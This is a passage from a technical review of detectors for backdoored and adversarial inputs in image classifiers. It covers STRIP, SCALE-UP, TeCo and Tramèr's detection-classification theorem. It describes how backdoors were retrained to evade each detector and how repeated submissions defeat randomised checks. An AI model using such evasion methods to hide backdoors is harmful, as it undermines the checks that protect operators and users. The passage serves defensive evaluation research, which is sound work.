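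If 3% of benign inputs look at least as suspicious as the input being tested under noise, and 0.2% do under scaling, the combined score is 0.2%. The cutoff is set from the combined scores, so it already accounts for any overlap.

Kou and colleagues merge two measurements in a similar way. One is how much more than usual the agent's internal state changes when they blur part of the screen (u), and the other is how much less than usual it changes when they alter the instruction (v). The combined score is

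$$\sqrt{\max(u,0)^2 + \max(v,0)^2}$$

If u is 3 and v is −4, the score is 3. Adding u and v would give −1, so the normal result on one test would hide the abnormal result on the other.

They also run a first test that takes little compute and lets through about 5% of benign steps and 98% to 100% of triggered ones. Steps that don't get through receive the lowest possible score, and a single threshold on the final score holds the overall false-positive rate to 1%. The second stage can therefore flag one in five of the benign steps it receives, whereas on its own it could flag only one in a hundred.

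*IDEA* needs the model's weights, but the same arithmetic works for a black-box filter that checks confidence first and label consistency second. The detection results may be somewhat inflated, because Kou and colleagues chose the form of the combined score after seeing all five attack types they tested.

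## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows the score

Most of the detection rates reported so far come from attacks not designed to fool the detector. An adaptive attacker knows how the score works and builds the attack to pass it. For backdoored inputs, the most useful evidence comes from the STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo papers, each of which attacks its own detector. For adversarial inputs, a theorem also helps show which claims are plausible.

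### Why success against fixed attacks proves little

A test on a fixed attack measures how the detector handles only that attack, but an attacker will choose whichever attack works best. Suppose a detector catches 99% of inputs from each of nine attacks and 5% from a tenth. Its average detection rate across the ten attacks is 89.6%, but it will catch an attacker who knows about the tenth only 5% of the time.

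*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detectors of adversarial inputs and got past all of them. It concluded that the properties the detectors relied on weren't intrinsic to adversarial inputs. Researchers then began attacking their own defences before publishing. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

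Tramèr and colleagues studied 13 recent defences and substantially weakened every one, although almost all had come with an adaptive test. One was the log-odds test of Roth and colleagues, whose detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. The tools for stronger tests already existed, but defenders often reused an adaptive attack built for an earlier defence without rethinking it for their own.

A defender's own adaptive test gives only an upper limit on how well the detector would do against the best attack. If the detector does badly, that is strong evidence of a weakness, but it may do well just because the test was weak. A benchmark can't remove this uncertainty either. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, runs a standard set of attacks on each model but also invites adaptive tests, which it says "cannot be standardized by definition".

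### What a fair test has to state

A reader can't interpret an adaptive result without knowing three things:

- **What the attacker knows.** This could include the model's weights, the detector's code, its threshold and its random draws. It also matters what the attacker sees after each attempt, such as a score or only a refusal.
- **What the attacker controls.** Someone making an adversarial input controls only that input, within a stated limit on the change. Someone planting a backdoor also controls some or all of the training, and so can change how benign inputs score. The defender should therefore set the threshold using benign inputs on the attacked model.
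- **What passing the detector costs.** An adversarial input may need a larger change. A backdoor may work less often, lower the model's ordinary accuracy or become easier to disrupt.

For adversarial inputs, it also matters how a test measures the size of the change to the input. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a framework for testing robustness, evaluated ten classifiers using several such measures and argues that this reveals worst-case failures that a single measure would miss.

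The most useful single result is the share of all attack attempts that both produce the wrong label and pass the detector, at a false-positive rate the operator would accept. None of the three tests below reports this share, so we have to infer the attacks' effect from AUROC, attack success and accuracy.

Some tests are useful and difficult but not adaptive, because the attack does not try to change the property that the detector measures. Guo and colleagues enlarged the trigger patch on Tiny ImageNet and found that SCALE-UP's AUROC stayed above 0.93. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 model, first with a different target class for each and then with the same class for all. At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of triggered images.

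### STRIP: making the entropies match

STRIP flags an image if the model's outputs stay too certain when the detector blends in other images. Gao and colleagues trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 model to be uncertain about blended triggered images as well. The cost to the attacker was tiny:

| | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to pass STRIP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on benign images | 87.34% | 86.61% |
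| Attack success rate | 100% | 99.95% |
| Entropy of benign images | 1.11 bits on average | Above 3.0 bits |
| Entropy of triggered images | Far below benign | Similar to benign |

Gao and colleagues argue that a defender would still notice this attack, because the benign entropies no longer follow a normal distribution and are close to the maximum of 3.32 bits for ten classes. The defender would see this when setting the threshold, without triggered images. The same thing happened on traffic signs.

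This is a real safeguard, but unlike STRIP, it casts doubt on the whole model and doesn't identify which inputs contain the trigger. The operator also has to know which entropies are normal for that kind of model. This attack made no attempt to keep the benign entropies normal, so the test doesn't show what an attacker would have to give up to do so.

*TED++* (2025) attributes this vulnerability to STRIP's reliance on a dominant trigger. An attacker who controls training can weaken the trigger's dominance when inputs are blended and preserve it otherwise.

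### SCALE-UP: evasion that noise can disrupt

Guo and colleagues attacked SCALE-UP by training a BadNets model on CIFAR-10 with an extra objective aimed at the detector. SCALE-UP's AUROC fell from 0.971 on the ordinary attack to 0.467 on this one. Reversing the rule would give only 0.533, so the score was almost useless against this attack.

However, random Gaussian noise with a magnitude below 0.3 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) greatly reduced the new backdoor's success rate, while having little effect on the ordinary backdoor. Guo and colleagues suspect that the extra objective stops the model from generalising well on triggered images. They conclude that defenders can easily block the attack by adding noise.

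"Easily" seems too strong, because noise harms benign images too and models differ in how much they tolerate. Guo and colleagues found that noise of magnitude 0.05 barely affected accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 model that Yu and colleagues used tolerated much less. The attacker in this test prepared for SCALE-UP but not for noise. The experiment doesn't show whether an attacker who expected both could produce a sturdier backdoor or would find that the two goals conflict.

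### TeCo: a high price for one attack and a low one for another

TeCo flags images that withstand some kinds of corruption much better than others. Liu, Li and colleagues retrained three backdoors on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for this unevenness. The weight sets how much the penalty counts during training, and a weight of 0 is the ordinary attack. (They call the third attack SSBA; it is the sample-specific attack ISSBA.)

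| Attack | Weight | AUROC | Reported F1 | Accuracy on benign images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 91.5% | 95.0% |
| BadNets | 0.001 | 0.576 | 0.593 | 51.1% | 73.9% |
| BadNets | 0.0001 | 0.657 | 0.654 | 79.8% | 37.2% |
| BadNets | 0.00001 | 0.675 | 0.666 | 85.5% | 30.0% |
| Low-frequency overlay | 0 | 0.939 | 0.937 | 92.9% | 98.9% |
| Low-frequency overlay | 0.001 | 0.859 | 0.848 | 80.2% | 94.4% |
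| Low-frequency overlay | 0.0001 | 0.922 | 0.915 | 88.6% | 95.0% |
| Low-frequency overlay | 0.00001 | 0.867 | 0.886 | 89.6% | 94.8% |
| SSBA | 0 | 0.868 | 0.884 | 92.7% | 97.2% |
| SSBA | 0.001 | 0.713 | 0.731 | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| SSBA | 0.0001 | 0.648 | 0.728 | 89.3% | 91.6% |
| SSBA | 0.00001 | 0.591 | 0.685 | 89.8% | 91.7% |

Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can avoid TeCo "to some degree" but sacrifice attack performance. BadNets clearly fits this conclusion, since it lost either most of its success rate or much of the model's accuracy. The conclusion fits SSBA much less well. At the smallest weight, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591, while the model's accuracy dropped by about three percentage points and attack success stayed near 92%. Most attackers would probably accept that trade, and a buyer with no clean model for comparison might not notice the lost accuracy.

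The BadNets rows also overstate how well the evasion worked. The test set contained 9,000 triggered images, one for every CIFAR-10 test image outside the target class, so it seems to include images on which the trigger failed. If 70% of triggers fail, as at the smallest weight, and TeCo can't tell those images from benign ones, the AUROC would fall to 0.3 × 0.911 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62 even if the successful triggers were as easy to detect as before. The same calculation for SSBA gives 0.84, far above the measured 0.591, so successful SSBA triggers did become harder to detect.

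On two other datasets, TeCo held up well against SSBA with the smallest weight. Its AUROC was 0.910 on traffic signs and 0.914 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.943 and 0.968 for the ordinary attack. At the best threshold, it caught about 91% of triggered traffic signs and apparently flagged 13% of benign ones. On CIFAR-100, it caught 88% of triggered images and flagged 6% of benign ones.

Liu, Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the adaptive attack is unstable. But they reused the weight that had worked best on CIFAR-10, and an attacker would choose a weight for each dataset. Even on CIFAR-10 they may not have found the best one, because SSBA became harder to detect each time they reduced the weight. I think the results show that TeCo can fail badly against an adaptive attacker, but not how often.

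### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

For adversarial inputs, Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a strong claim about detection is also a strong claim about classification. Here a "detector" means the whole system, which either returns a label or rejects the input. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

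- It gives x itself the correct label.
- For every altered image within ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects.

From any such detector, we can build a classifier that never rejects:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of the incoming one for any that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.
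3. If the search finds nothing, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, its label is correct, because the image is within ε of x. If the detector rejects it, the search must find an image the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the altered image. The search may find a different image first, but that image is also within ε/2 of the altered one and therefore within ε of x, so any label the detector gives it is correct.

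The new classifier is therefore correct under every change of up to ε/2 on every image where the detector was robust up to ε. A detector that is robust on 90% of images at 8/255 per pixel gives a classifier that is robust on at least 90% at 4/255. Building this classifier requires no extra training data, but the search in step 2 is far too slow to run on a real neural network.

### The reverse construction is a worst-case consistency test

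Tramèr also proves the converse. The construction takes a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and accepts an image only if every point within ε/2 of it gets the same label. This is a label consistency test that requires agreement over all small changes, whereas a practical detector might check 20 random ones.

To see why it works, suppose the classifier is robust on an image x. Every point within ε/2 of x gets the correct label, so the detector accepts x. If an attacker moves x by up to ε, the point halfway between the two images is within ε/2 of both. If the detector accepts the altered image, the halfway point must share its label. The halfway point also has the correct label because it is within ε/2 of x, so the altered image's label is correct too.

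A test with random copies has no such guarantee. All 20 copies can keep their label even though a change in one direction would flip it, and an adaptive attacker can look for images where this happens.

The worst-case test also rejects every benign image that lies too close to a boundary. A detector built this way from the adversarially trained ResNet-18 mentioned earlier would accept and correctly label only about 37% of benign images, which is the model's accuracy under attack. One built from an ordinary model would reject nearly everything.

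For some classifiers, one can prove that no small change to a given input alters its label, which makes an approximate version of the test practical. Tramèr compares a classifier that is provably robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 4/255 with a separately developed detector that is provably robust on 37% for changes of up to 8/255. The percentages are close although the detector's limit is twice as large, which fits the theorem's factor of two.

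### Using the theorem to check published claims

The theorem gives a quick way to judge a new detector for adversarial inputs. First convert its published results into a robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{classification error} + \text{false-positive rate} + \text{share of attacks missed})$$

The next step is to compare this figure with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. For one CIFAR-10 detector, subtracting the classification error (5%), false-positive rate (20%) and miss rate (19%) from 100% gives 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of at half the distance had a robust accuracy of 10%.

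Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr checked, 12 implied a classifier better than the state of the art. Four of the 14 have appeared in earlier sections:

| Detector | Dataset and limit | Implied robust accuracy at half the limit | Best known classifier there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Xu and colleagues (feature squeezing) | ImageNet, ℓ2 of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
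| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet, 26/255 | 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues (log-odds) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The log-odds test passed this check but still failed later, so passing it is no evidence that a detector is secure. The 66% seems to come from the adaptive test by Roth and colleagues, which had a detection rate of 71.4%. Their main result, against ordinary PGD, would have implied a robust accuracy of 95% and failed the check.

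The benchmark for robust accuracy has changed since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, for a model that classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. That comparison, from July 2026, covers models published up to 2024. Among other recent papers, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists another model as first on the leaderboard, and *Auto-ART* describes 70.69% as state of the art.

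A claim that a detector scores much more than 75% at 16/255 would therefore imply a breakthrough in classification. For a detector tested at 8/255, the relevant classifier limit is 4/255. Bunzel's leading model must score between 75.28% and 93.6% at that limit, because a tighter limit can only make the attack harder, so a claim of 95% for the detector would still be implausible.

The check should not be treated as a refutation, for two reasons. First, a classifier with unlimited computing time might be more robust than today's best classifiers. Tramèr concedes this is possible but doubts it, since adversarial training already fits the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly and seems limited more by data than by computing power. Second, the check treats results on fixed attacks as claims about all attacks. If a team claimed only to detect PGD, its measurements could be correct but would not be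 evidence of security.

### Why the theorem doesn't cover backdoored inputs

The proof needs a measure of distance in which the distance between two images is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Patch triggers don't meet this requirement. If we measure a patch by the size of the contiguous area it covers, an image with a small patch in the left corner is close to the original, and so is one with a small patch in the right corner. But the two patched images are far apart, because a single area covering both corners would take up much of the image. Tramèr notes this problem for adversarial patches. Gao and colleagues write that triggers generally involve changes of unlimited magnitude, so that they still work when a camera photographs them.

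The theorem would still have little bearing on a faint trigger spread over the whole image, even if the trigger fell within a distance limit. The theorem assumes a detector that handles every change within ε. A backdoor detector is meant only to catch inputs with a trigger, and could do that perfectly while missing every adversarial input.

The converse doesn't help either, because its detector accepts images with stable labels, including a triggered image whose label stays the same under every change within ε/2. With no comparable shortcut for judging a backdoor detector, the defender has to train backdoored models designed to evade it.

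### Whether secrecy and randomness help

Secrecy can help against attackers who can only query the service. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) gives a provable guarantee against adversarial inputs when the attacker sees only the returned label or a refusal to answer. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker with a copy of the system. An operator can at least avoid returning the detector's score, which would show an attacker whether each attempt was getting closer to evading detection.

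For backdoored inputs, keeping the random draws secret may not help much. STRIP already blends in randomly chosen images, and Gao and colleagues matched the entropies of backdoored and clean inputs with a model that had not seen the particular blends used in the test. The attacker needed to know only the type of perturbation.

Tramèr says the theorem for adversarial inputs extends easily to randomised detectors, so random perturbations don't escape it either. They can also create a new weakness. If a detector makes fresh random draws for each submission and catches an input 90% of the time, an attacker who submits that input ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. Deriving the draws from the input and a secret key would give identical submissions the same result. Slightly altered copies would still get new draws, so the operator should also limit repeated attempts.

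### Whether combining scores helps

Adding more tests of the same kind may not help. In Tramèr and colleagues' first attack on the log-odds test, the version with one source of noise detected 17% of the adversarial images, and the version with ten sources detected 10%. The ten-source version needed stricter thresholds to keep the same false-positive rate.

Backdoor detectors that share an assumption can also fail together. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested SCALE-UP, which amplifies the image, and IBD-PSC, which amplifies the model's weights. Both worked against three older attacks but failed to detect a newer one called Grond.

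Combining tests is more promising if passing one makes it harder to pass the other. Yu and colleagues found such a conflict for adversarial inputs, but their combined detector still missed about half the attacks in the worst case. The fragile backdoor that evaded SCALE-UP suggests that a similar conflict might exist for backdoored inputs.

Recent work hasn't settled whether combined scores can withstand an attacker who knows them. *STEP* (2026) combined two kinds of test for audio backdoors, but the seven attacks in its main experiment weren't designed to evade the combination. A convincing evaluation would train a backdoor to evade both tests at once, then measure how often the backdoor still worked, how much it lowered accuracy on clean inputs and how many triggered inputs went undetected.
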